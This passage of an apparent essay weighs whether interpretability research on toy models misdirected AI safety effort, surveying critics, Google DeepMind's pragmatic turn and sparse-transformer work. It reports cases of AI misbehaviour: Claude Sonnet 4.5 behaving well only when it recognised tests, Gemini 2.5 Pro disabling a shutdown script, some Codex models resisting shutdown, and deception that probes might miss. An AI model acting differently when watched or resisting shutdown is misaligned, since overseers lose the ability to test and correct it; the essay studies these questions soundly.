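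## Whether toy work misdirected safety effort or trained researchers for it

Even if toy models produced real findings and useful methods, AI safety could still have lost more than it gained from them, because researchers could have spent that time on other work. Defenders answer that working on toy models also trains researchers, who may then be better prepared for harder problems.

### Two complaints about effort

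Casper complained about the balance between toy work and applications within interpretability. Other critics complain that interpretability as a whole takes up too much of the effort in AI safety. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) and *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, 2025) both argue this at length. Neither work is mainly about algorithmic tasks, and Segerie notes that his essay is about models like GPT, not small ones.

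Casper's and Segerie's complaints call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one. Casper would move some researchers from toy models to practical problems in larger models. Segerie would move many researchers out of interpretability, for reasons that would hold even if nobody had studied toy models. His essay is therefore not direct evidence against toy models, but it does matter for the defence that toy work trains researchers, because training in interpretability is worth less if interpretability does little for safety.

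### Segerie's case and the replies

Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, started from Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks of AI. His main objection was that people could probably achieve each of these aims better without interpretability. For example, many researchers hope to detect whether a model is deceiving its developers. Segerie wrote that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found a deceptive model, its researchers would much more likely have found the deception by prompting the model than by interpretability alone. He added that interpretability usually explains things people have already noticed, as when researchers observed grokking before they looked inside the networks.

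Segerie was most worried about newcomers. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability was also among the most competitive subjects at MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors such as Nanda. Segerie had seen people try hard to get in, fail and lose their motivation. He admitted that he had steered too many of his own students towards interpretability. He thought interpretability was very good at attracting technical people to AI safety, but that most of them should then work on something else.

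Segerie suggested benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, research on attacks that make models misbehave, public education, and technical work to support regulation. He didn't want interpretability research to stop, and he was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a reply to the essay. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability was the best bet for a more principled understanding of deep learning. But he accepted, based on Segerie's figures, that junior researchers were probably putting too much weight on interpretability.

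Ngo also objected that Segerie had named alternatives without showing that they were better. Segerie conceded that he had not yet made the positive case for work on governance and coordination, and said he hoped to do so in another post. This gap is serious because showing that interpretability has weak prospects doesn't establish that effort was misdirected, unless people could have done something more valuable instead.

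Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had turned out wrong and that he had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering models through their activations. He still stood by his claims about priorities. After the practical tests of 2025, sparse autoencoders look like a weaker reason for his optimism.

### Greenblatt and Shlegeris question Nanda

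In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research discussed these questions with Nanda in the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* They were less hostile than Segerie. Greenblatt thought mechanistic interpretability was a reasonable bet for some of the field's resources, and was willing to support it for a while even if other methods were more productive, much as a government might subsidise a young industry. But he wanted researchers to try the other methods too and compare the results.

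Shlegeris said that a research programme should have either a way to measure whether it is getting more useful or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful, and he was concerned about work with neither. He told Nanda that the people he was supervising at MATS should therefore try to do something immediately useful or test the most ambitious hopes for the field, rather than extend mediocre explanations to bigger models. A better way to add modulo 113 would have no practical use, so a study of modular addition can meet this standard only through an argument about what it will lead to.

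Nanda agreed that interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. But he suggested that a promising direction can be worth pursuing even if researchers struggle to say where it leads, as long as they get some feedback from reality. He was also encouraged that models contain structure people can understand, because the models might have been a complete mess.

Much of the dialogue is about how much of a model's performance an explanation has to account for. Researchers often measure this in much the same way that Redwood scored its explanations of the bracket network, but on a scale from a crude baseline, such as guessing each word from how common it is, to the intact model. This scale is a problem because even a weak language model performs far better than such a baseline. The invented losses below show the consequence.

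| What predicts the text | Loss | Share of the large model's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Crude baseline | 7.0 | 0% |
| An explanation of the large model | 2.5 | 90% |
| A smaller, weaker model | 2.1 | 98% |
| The large model | 2.0 | 100% |

The explanation scores 90% but predicts text worse than the smaller model. It might cover only grammar and common facts, and leave out everything that makes the large model more capable and possibly more dangerous. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below about 98% would perform no better than GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, so he thought researchers should aim for about 99%.

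Nanda called this a compelling point but did not accept the threshold. He expected the differences that matter for safety to come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, which researchers could study. He also said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he became convinced it needed 99%, because he expected models to be large piles of heuristics that interact in messy ways.

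Explanations of language models fell far short of this level. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought the simplest account of induction heads, that they continue repeated text, might explain only 10% to 20% of what these heads contribute to a model. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words. His students Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing could account for 77% of that head's contribution, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation.

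A student who learns on toy models, such as the network that does modular addition, gets used to nearly complete explanations. With a language model, the student has to judge whether the unexplained part matters, and a network that does only one thing offers little practice at that.

Greenblatt doubted that even much better mechanistic interpretability could rule out deception. Any part of a model that researchers had not explained might contain the deception, and parts that each look harmless might combine to produce it. He thought interpretability was unlikely to shift the odds against deception by more than a factor of ten, which would lower a 50% probability of deception to about 9%. He thought it might more easily provide strong evidence that a model is deceptive, by helping researchers find inputs that make the model misbehave.

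Oliver Habryka, who moderated the discussion, suggested starting by watching whether neurons associated with murder or deception become active when someone asks a model an innocent question. Greenblatt replied that a probe would probably do this better than individual neurons or SAE features. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, though he would have trusted an SAE feature somewhat more. His team at Google DeepMind published its comparison of probes and SAE features on harmful requests more than a year later. This delay supports Greenblatt's complaint about missing comparisons, but it concerns work on language models, not algorithmic toy models.

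By then Nanda was already trying to interest his MATS students in why language models make things up, refuse requests and give in to jailbreaks. Shlegeris said these problems were much harder than anything researchers had solved with interpretability, and that he would be shocked if the students succeeded by his standards. A week later, Andy Arditi posted early experiments on how a Llama 2 chat model refuses requests, and linked to the dialogue. In May 2024, another post that linked to it described circuits in transformers trained on an algorithmic task, searching trees. Toy work continued after the criticism, but some of the people in training were already working on other things.

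Greenblatt was sorry that they had not reached agreement, or even found the claim their disagreement depended on. Wentworth, who had not taken part, commented that researchers don't need a complete explanation to make progress on large models. They could look for a few variables that almost completely determine some other part of the computation, which would show that the rest of the network can be ignored for that part. Rohin Shah replied that mechanistic interpretability already tries to do this and that the main problem is that it is hard. If Wentworth is right that such partial results are valuable, researchers have less reason to retreat to small networks because those are the only ones they can explain completely.

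### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than Segerie or Greenblatt, arguing that people should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They argue that a large AI model is a complex system, and that scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. They also doubt that anyone could explain in a paragraph what the terabytes of weights in a leading model do. A short explanation would also tend to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

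They add that interpretability researchers have had more than a decade to show results. They describe five lines of work that raised hopes and then disappointed, from pictures of what excites a neuron to SAEs. In one, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and found components that seemed to carry out a particular task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. None of the five is a study of an algorithmic toy model.

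The list is a fair warning, but it makes the record of mechanistic interpretability look longer and worse than it is. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to influence the output. Barez and colleagues classify these separately from mechanistic methods because they don't explain the computation in between. One method's failure doesn't mean the next will fail, but five disappointments are a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before investing in a sixth.

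Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that the field attracts mathematically minded people who like neat and complete explanations. If so, algorithmic toy models should especially tempt them, since these models come closest to providing such explanations. But the article offers no evidence about why people chose the field, and people who like neat explanations may also have good reasons for choosing it.

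As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, a method of finding patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on this method himself, so he has a stake in the comparison. Segerie had advised newcomers, half in jest, to ask themselves what Dan Hendrycks would do, because Hendrycks didn't work on interpretability, but by 2025 Hendrycks was recommending a form of it. Representation engineering requires recording, comparing and altering activations, all of which a student can learn on a small network.

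Potts, the Stanford professor who urged his colleagues to work on problems that matter, published his answer to sceptics three months after Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. He addresses both of their arguments without mentioning either author. On complexity, he replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that anyone will find an explanation short enough to use.

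His account of the field's record includes cases in which interpretability helped people improve AI models. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Segerie uses much the same example as an argument against interpretability, because he thinks that making AI more capable also makes it more dangerous. Anyone who judges research by its effect on safety can't simply count such improvements as benefits.

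Potts concedes most on safety, where he says he still has no success story. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the instructions the model receives. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. If his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise.

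He also recommends that interpretability researchers diversify away from AI safety, since their work is valuable for linguistics, cognitive science and AI in general. Some people who study toy models are mainly curious about how networks learn and would never have worked on safety, so their work was not misdirected safety effort, whether or not it was worthwhile.

### How much effort went into toy models

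Nobody seems to know what share of interpretability research, or of AI safety research, went into algorithmic toy models. Casper's statement that exploratory and toy work took up most of the effort was an impression, and it covered more than algorithmic tasks. Segerie's figures count interpretability projects of every kind, so the toy-model share of ARENA projects could be anywhere from zero to 88%, depending on how many of the 14 interpretability projects used toy models.

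Surveys of the field don't show how many studies used toy models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts hundreds of papers and posts by research agenda, though its writers say that they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. Its entry on pragmatic interpretability defines the agenda by its aim of solving concrete safety problems without fully reverse-engineering a model, not by the size of the network. Counting the papers under such headings therefore wouldn't give the number of toy studies.

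The review's page on evaluations, one of the alternatives, lists 34 papers on testing what models can do, 13 on whether they can act by themselves over long tasks, 11 on how well they understand their own situation, and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. So by 2025 there was a substantial literature on the dangerous-capability tests that Segerie wanted, even if interpretability had drawn some researchers away. These counts don't show whether that literature was large enough, or whether it would have grown faster with more people.

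Without a count, it matters how long people spent on toy models. One estimate is that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. If 200 newcomers each spent some time on an algorithmic toy model, the total effort would depend on how long each of them spent on it.

| Time each newcomer spent | Total | Compared with one year's work by 600 people |
|---|---|---|
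| 1 month | 17 years | 3% |
| 3 months | 50 years | 8% |
| 1 year | 200 years | 33% |

The number of newcomers is invented, but the table shows why two people could disagree about whether the same student projects were a problem. The projects took little effort away from other safety work if most students moved on after a month, but a lot if toy models became their research topic for years.

### Toy problems as training

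Toy problems suit beginners because they are quick, need little compute and are easy to check. A newcomer can train a network and start analysing it the same day, and a mistake wastes an afternoon rather than a month of computing time. Students also learn techniques that researchers use on language models, such as ablation and swapping activations between inputs.

One commenter thought that many MATS projects came from Nanda's list of open problems and that students chose them mainly to build skills. The commenter compared this with older sciences, in which people can spend years learning to think and use their tools on problems that no serious researcher would work on. On this view, counting toy projects exaggerates how much of the field's research was about toy models, just as counting school titrations would exaggerate how much of chemistry is about titration.

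The comparison works only if students treat the exercise as practice. Chemistry students don't usually publish their titrations as research, but a newcomer who explained a small network in 2023 could publish the result and get attention for it. Nanda's practice tasks also appeared in a list of open problems, which made it easy to mistake practice for research.

Besides missing out on practice with networks whose purpose they don't know, students who train on toy models may learn to be too confident. Segerie recalled spending five hours on how induction heads work and coming away with a feeling of understanding that he later considered mostly false. The two teams that first explained the shuffling networks made a similar mistake. That story is a good lesson in caution only for students who hear all of it, since the first part alone encourages overconfidence.

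Some of the researchers behind the best-known toy studies later worked on larger models. Nanda helped test SAEs on language models, and Michaud and Tegmark moved from grokking to circular features in language models. Bilal Chughtai, who led the study of group operations, was later a main author of a broad survey of the field's open problems.

These careers fit the claim that working on toy models trains researchers, but they are weak evidence for it. All four researchers did unusually successful work on toy models and might have done well wherever they started. Someone who spent six months on a LeetCode exercise and then left the field would not appear in a list like this. No one seems to have published a study that tracks ordinary students from their first project, records what they were doing two or three years later and assesses whether the project helped.

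Some evidence also suggests that students don't have to start with algorithmic tasks. While at MATS, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing studied the head that discourages repetition in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model that runs on modest hardware. Work on such a model is slower to check because nobody knows the right explanation, but it gives students practice with incomplete explanations from the start. Defenders therefore have to show that students learn something from toy models that they don't learn from small language models, or learn it enough faster to justify starting there.

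Guidance for newcomers has changed since Nanda described algorithmic tasks as interpretability on easy mode. The 2025 *Shallow review* is partly meant to orient new researchers. It describes pragmatic interpretability as applying interpretability skills to concrete problems, such as detecting hidden goals, and measuring progress with proxy tasks. Nanda, whose team at DeepMind had changed its own strategy, is among the names listed. In 2026, Barez and colleagues matched common safety applications, such as monitoring a model for lies or auditing it before release, to promising methods so that researchers would know where to test theirs.

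This advice has researchers start from a safety problem and look for tools that might help, whereas the easier problems on Nanda's list had them start from a task and work out what a network had learned. But the newer advice still relies on people having interpretability skills, and it offers less guidance on how to acquire them. Barez and colleagues also name toy models with known mechanisms as one possible basis for shared benchmarks. A newcomer who builds one of these models still works on a small network, but does so to test a method that others will use.

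### What people would otherwise have done

Work on toy models misdirected safety effort only if the people doing it could have done something more useful for safety, and at least some of them probably would have. Critics have said more about the first condition than the second.

Segerie's own observation that interpretability attracts people makes the second condition harder to meet. Suppose that interpretability brings 100 people into AI safety, and that a year of interpretability work is worth one unit and a year of other safety work is worth two. If 70 of them would have done other safety work anyway, interpretability lowers the value of their work from 140 units a year to 100. If only 30 would have, it raises the value from 60 to 100. At these values, interpretability does harm only if more than half of its recruits would have worked on safety without it.

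The best outcome in this example is that interpretability attracts all 100 people and many of them soon move on to other work. Segerie seems to have wanted something like this when he said that most recruits should do something else. That outcome would also strengthen the case for toy models, which are an inexpensive and enjoyable introduction. But it depends on people leaving, and early success on a toy model may encourage them to stay, as Wentworth's story about easy problems suggests. If a popular subject draws hundreds of applicants for a few places and the rejected ones give up on AI safety, their lost work also counts against the benefit of recruiting through that subject.

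Barez and colleagues treat opportunity cost as one of the four main risks of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, and expect it to matter mostly in the long term. They worry that interpretability research could take resources from measures that reduce risk sooner, such as safety training and safeguards based on a model's behaviour. Their main example is the computing needed to train one kind of substitute network, which makes circuits in a model with 9 billion weights easier to trace. This training can take thousands of GPU hours. Toy models need almost no computing, so the concern applies only to the time researchers spend on them.

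They advise anyone planning a large investment in the field to estimate how much more it would improve safety than other uses of the same resources would. They don't give an estimate themselves, and neither do Segerie or Hendrycks and Hiscott. The evidence for misdirected effort is strongest for newcomers around 2023, because even Ngo, who defended interpretability, thought too many of them were choosing it. The evidence is much weaker for algorithmic toy models, since nobody has shown how many people worked on them for long or what those people gave up.

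Training programmes such as MATS could learn more than anyone has so far by tracking applicants who just got an interpretability place and those who just missed one. The programmes turn away many applicants, and some people in the two groups must be about equally able. Comparing what they did over the next few years would show whether a place in interpretability drew people away from other safety work or kept them in the field. If the programmes also recorded who started on a toy model and who started on a language model, they could begin to test Casper's complaint separately from Segerie's.

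## How research priorities changed from 2020 to 2026

Casper and Segerie both published their critiques in 2023, when algorithmic tasks were popular and many newcomers were entering interpretability. The best-known work was on a full-size image network in 2020 and on commercial language models in 2024.

### From image networks to toy models and back

Researchers were finding meaningful parts in ordinary networks long before anyone explained how a transformer does addition. Barez and colleagues' history of the field describes a 2014 study of AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The network's early layers detected edges, and deeper layers responded to more complicated patterns. A year or two later, other researchers found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2020, Chris Olah and his colleagues built on such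 work in a research programme called Circuits, which treated a network as a set of meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. They studied a full-size image network rather than one shrunk to make it easier to explain.

Researchers began using toy models when they turned to transformers. In December 2021, Kaplan, McCandlish, Olah and other researchers at Anthropic published a study of transformers with at most two layers, in which they found induction heads. They studied these small models although they were worried about large language models, in which people keep discovering new abilities, including harmful ones, years after training.

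| When | What researchers studied | What the network had learned from |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Circuits in an image network | Photographs |
| 2021 | Transformers with at most two layers | Ordinary text |
| 2022 to 2023 | Modular addition, group operations, superposition | Artificial data |
| 2022 to 2023 | Single behaviours in GPT-2 small | Ordinary text |
| 2023 to 2024 | Features, first in small language models and then in Claude 3 Sonnet | Ordinary text |
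| 2025 | Traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary text |

The criticism about algorithmic tasks applies to only some of the work done over about two years. "Interpretability in the Wild," which studied sentences about John and Mary, was already a few months old when Casper's series appeared in February 2023.

Researchers had worked on larger networks before they turned to toy models. They switched to smaller ones when they moved from images to text, which could have been a retreat to an easier problem or a sensible way to learn about a new design. Anthropic's researchers were studying a commercial model within three years, so in their case the second explanation seems more likely. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), published three months after Casper's series, explained that the team was concentrating on superposition and acknowledged that they had often not made clear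 how they planned to scale up in the longer term.

### Real models, narrow inputs

Between the work on toy models and the work on commercial ones, researchers studied single behaviours in real language models. The best known example is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word in a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object. In their account, some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to direct attention away from John, and a final group copies the remaining name.

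GPT-2 small was not built for this task, so the study avoided one fault of the toy models. But the researchers still picked a behaviour they expected to be able to explain and examined the model on sentences made from templates.

In a 2023 forum exchange, a Redwood Research employee doubted that this taught people much more than training a toy model on the same kind of sentence would. The employee had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of the sort of web text that language models learn from, and thought the exact task was marginal to what these models need to do.

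The other participant might have preferred the toy model. A real model probably has many circuits superimposed on the one under study. Those other circuits may stay inactive on a narrow set of inputs, so an explanation can look complete but be misleading on ordinary text. With a toy model, a researcher can check an explanation on everything the network learned to do. The toy model may still teach nothing about larger models, but everyone can see that limitation.

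A study of sums alone would miss, for example, that Claude's feature for 6 plus 9 also helps it predict the years of journal volumes.

The Redwood employee also gave a reason to study real models on narrow inputs. If a model behaves strangely on one kind of request, people will want to know why that model did it, and studying a separately trained toy model can't explain that. This is a good defence of research on why jailbreaks work on a chat model. It is a weaker defence of research on how GPT-2 small completes sentences about John and Mary, since nobody was worried about that behaviour.

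### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In early December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the change, which had taken about a year. The team now works on problems it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of what people can. The team looks for problems that suit interpretability researchers' skills, whether or not solving them involves explaining a network.

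It measures progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can measure today and which should track progress towards a goal they can't measure yet. The team calls that goal a North Star.

The announcement's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well whenever it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and its activations on a prompt that suggested a real user. They subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from the activations while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In this example, the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and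 the proxy task is to do this with Sonnet 4.5.

The 8% could be misleading if the steering vector also contained something related to misalignment, because subtracting the vector might then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

Priorities changed partly because models had become more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers had seen only minor signs that models could recognise when they were being tested, so they had little opportunity to study how to suppress this ability. Researchers had also become better at training a specific fault into a model, such as a hidden goal, which gave them a test case with a known answer.

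The team was otherwise disappointed, and lists several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Superposition can spread across layers, and networks often compensate when a researcher removes a part, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Models increasingly write out long chains of reasoning and use other software, so explaining a single pass through the network is no longer enough. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave an error that shows no sign of going away. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), given the day after the announcement, Nanda said his team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve mediocre measures of how well SAEs reconstruct a model, and that he didn't think he had learned much from it.

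The team also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. It did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. While solving a series of mathematics problems, the model learned that the computer it was using would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers never examined the model's activations. They read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down came first, it always complied. This explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

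The announcement advises researchers who want to follow their curiosity to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future AI systems in important ways. The team excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, and models deliberately trained to have faults, because it considers them so artificial that a researcher could easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It accepts that projects on these models can be great, but expects them to have an especially convincing North Star and proxy task. Casper had asked for much the same in 2023.

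Nanda's study of modular addition would have had mixed success under these rules. The team aims to review an exploratory project after two weeks, by which time Nanda had just worked out the algorithm. He could have shown that his explanation made correct predictions, which the team accepts as evidence that an insight is true. His stated goal of anticipating abrupt changes in what models can do might have counted as a North Star, but his progress measures couldn't have predicted when his own network would grok.

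### Whether critics caused the turn

Critics influenced the team. Casper commented on a draft of the announcement, and Google DeepMind names him, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Potts among the people who had made the same points earlier.

However, the dates suggest that criticism alone was not enough to change priorities. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, after both Casper's series and the dialogue with Greenblatt and Shlegeris had appeared. By Nanda's account, the team changed direction when it began to ask what it could do with SAEs, tried them on practical tasks and found that simpler methods worked better whenever it already knew which concept it was looking for.

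Criticism may still have suggested what to test, since Casper and Greenblatt had both wanted comparisons with other methods. Without it, the disappointed team might have kept trying to reduce the SAEs' error. The team also needed a better project, and more capable models made one possible. Nanda said researchers couldn't have studied evaluation awareness this way even a year earlier.

The complaint about algorithmic tasks probably contributed least. By 2024 the team was already working on language models, and the goal it gave up was explaining a network completely.

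All of this relies on the team's own account of its reasons. The team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. It also says the best argument for its approach is now that the approach seems to work, which is a reason to continue but doesn't explain why the team started.

One commenter objected to choosing research by its expected effect, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a practical aim, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it.

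### The case for full understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Speaking for himself, he argued that the field should keep trying to understand neural networks fully.

In his first argument, Leo Gao compares studying a model to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger to look inside the program as it runs. Gao thinks researchers who rely on a model's behaviour are like the programmer who prints values. They learn little from each experiment, and a model that is scheming may behave exactly like one that isn't.

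He also wants knowledge that will outlast current models. Developers can't tell when a safety method will stop working unless they know why it works. Knowing why gives them a better chance of noticing that a new kind of model no longer meets the conditions the method depends on.

Nanda's team had complained that researchers who pursue full understanding find it hard to tell whether they are making progress. Leo Gao disagrees, and suggests replacing a network's activations with the values an explanation predicts, then checking whether the network still performs well. Causal scrubbing can test circuits in a similar way. Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so they use weaker measures and try to work up to the stricter ones. He sees the zero scores as room for improvement, but they also suggest that full understanding is far away.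 He adds that researchers have little incentive to publish a more rigorous result if it looks no more impressive than an older one.

Google DeepMind and Leo Gao disagree about what counts as progress. Google DeepMind thinks people should judge ambitious work, like any other approach, by whether it helps with practical tasks. Gao thinks an explanation that passes a stricter test is progress even if nobody has a use for it yet.

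One commenter replied that no one could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the network. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if researchers settled for a reasonably reliable answer.

Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by arguing that if developers use a probe to detect deception and keep only the models that pass, they will tend to select models whose deception the probe can't detect. If developers understood where the deception came from, they might be able to correct the cause, and the deception might be harder to hide.

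A third wanted to go back to toy models with one layer and understand them fully before moving on to two layers and four. This plan at least has a clear next step, but ARC's failure to explain a network with 432 weights suggests that step could take a long time.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Leo Gao's main evidence was *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study that he and others at OpenAI had published the month before. They tried to make networks easier to understand by changing the training method. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron has connections to the whole residual stream, so the network can spread a concept over many neurons. If each neuron has only a few connections, training is more likely to keep the concept in one place.

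The researchers trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well when every part outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation on ordinary training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

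The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes one list or two nested ones. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average exceeds a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network correctly closes two lists. But two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would cause this error. Long lists also caused it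 in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

This result is strong because the explanation predicted a mistake that the researchers could check for without looking inside the network. Google DeepMind recommends the same kind of test. The circuit also resembles the one in Redwood's toy network, which tracked the proportion of open brackets instead of counting them, so that finding from an algorithmic task may have a counterpart in networks that learn from real code.

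The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn which patterns to look for in larger ordinary models.

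Researchers can also train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. In an early test with a four-layer model, researchers changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

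The streetlight charge applies to this study in an unusual way, because the researchers both chose the tasks and made the network easier to understand. They analysed three circuits by hand and say they chose them because they seemed simple, so these circuits are poor evidence about the rest of the network. The 16-fold difference is more informative because it is an average over all 20 tasks, although the researchers wrote those tasks themselves.

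The worry about narrow inputs also remains. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter for text that the task doesn't include.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this worry in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by starting from single weights instead of chosen tasks. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs, deleted them one at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the network's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when each weight matters, for example after verbs such as "shouted".

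To score a rule, they restored the deleted weight only where the rule applied. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces this increase to 0.002. The rule then recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover very little, such as 10% if the increase is still 0.009. A rule passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the effect and the second at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

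| Network | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rules | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helped, and its advantage was larger on new text. But even in a network designed to be understandable, 85% of the sampled weights had no reliable short rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Ordinary models may still have understandable parts despite their low figures, since a single weight may be the wrong part to look at.

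### Six kinds of research in 2026

By 2026, the field had other aims besides full understanding and practical usefulness. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations and estimate how soon each might have an effect and how well it works on large models.

| Orientation | Aim | Time to impact | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Help with safety problems without complete understanding | Short | High |
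| Ambitious | Explain completely how a network computes | Long | Low |
| Developmental | Explain how circuits and abilities form in training | Long | Low |
| Across time | Predict and influence what a model will learn | Medium | Medium |
| Introspective | Get models to report accurately on their own workings | Medium | High |
| Automated | Use software to find and check explanations | Short | Medium |

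Barez and colleagues write that the ambitious approach still gets its results mainly in small, controlled settings, and that it is unclear whether these results transfer to leading models. They rate this approach as the most robust to deceptive models, but their ratings are judgements, and nobody has a complete explanation of a large model with which to test this one.

Some of the questions studied in toy models have categories of their own, though toy models do not. Grokking, for instance, raises a question about how models change during training. Researchers who study interpretability across time hope to predict such changes, as did the work on progress measures, but they study language models and look for early signs in a model's activations that it will later misbehave.

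Pragmatic researchers can't assume that looking inside a model is useful either. Barez and colleagues report that AI agents that investigate other models don't yet clearly benefit from current tools for reading activations. They recommend investing in several kinds of safety research, and consider how to divide resources among the six orientations an open problem that technical work alone can't settle.

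### Whether proxy tasks are another streetlight

A proxy task has to be measurable, so critics could say that pragmatic researchers have only moved to a different streetlight. Nanda's description of how his team chooses projects gives this criticism some support. The team starts with everything that might help AGI go well, keeps what seems critical and suits its skills, then drops whatever it can't study on today's models.

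But researchers can measure a result without knowing that it will be good. The team expected SAEs to do well at detecting harmful requests, but linear probes did better. A task on which researchers' favourite method can fail provides much better evidence than one picked because the method would work. The earlier filters also require some connection with safety, which most algorithmic tasks lack.

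The greater danger is that a method does well on the proxy but badly on the real problem. Google DeepMind warns about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it. Its example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector could score very well on a test made of such cases and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

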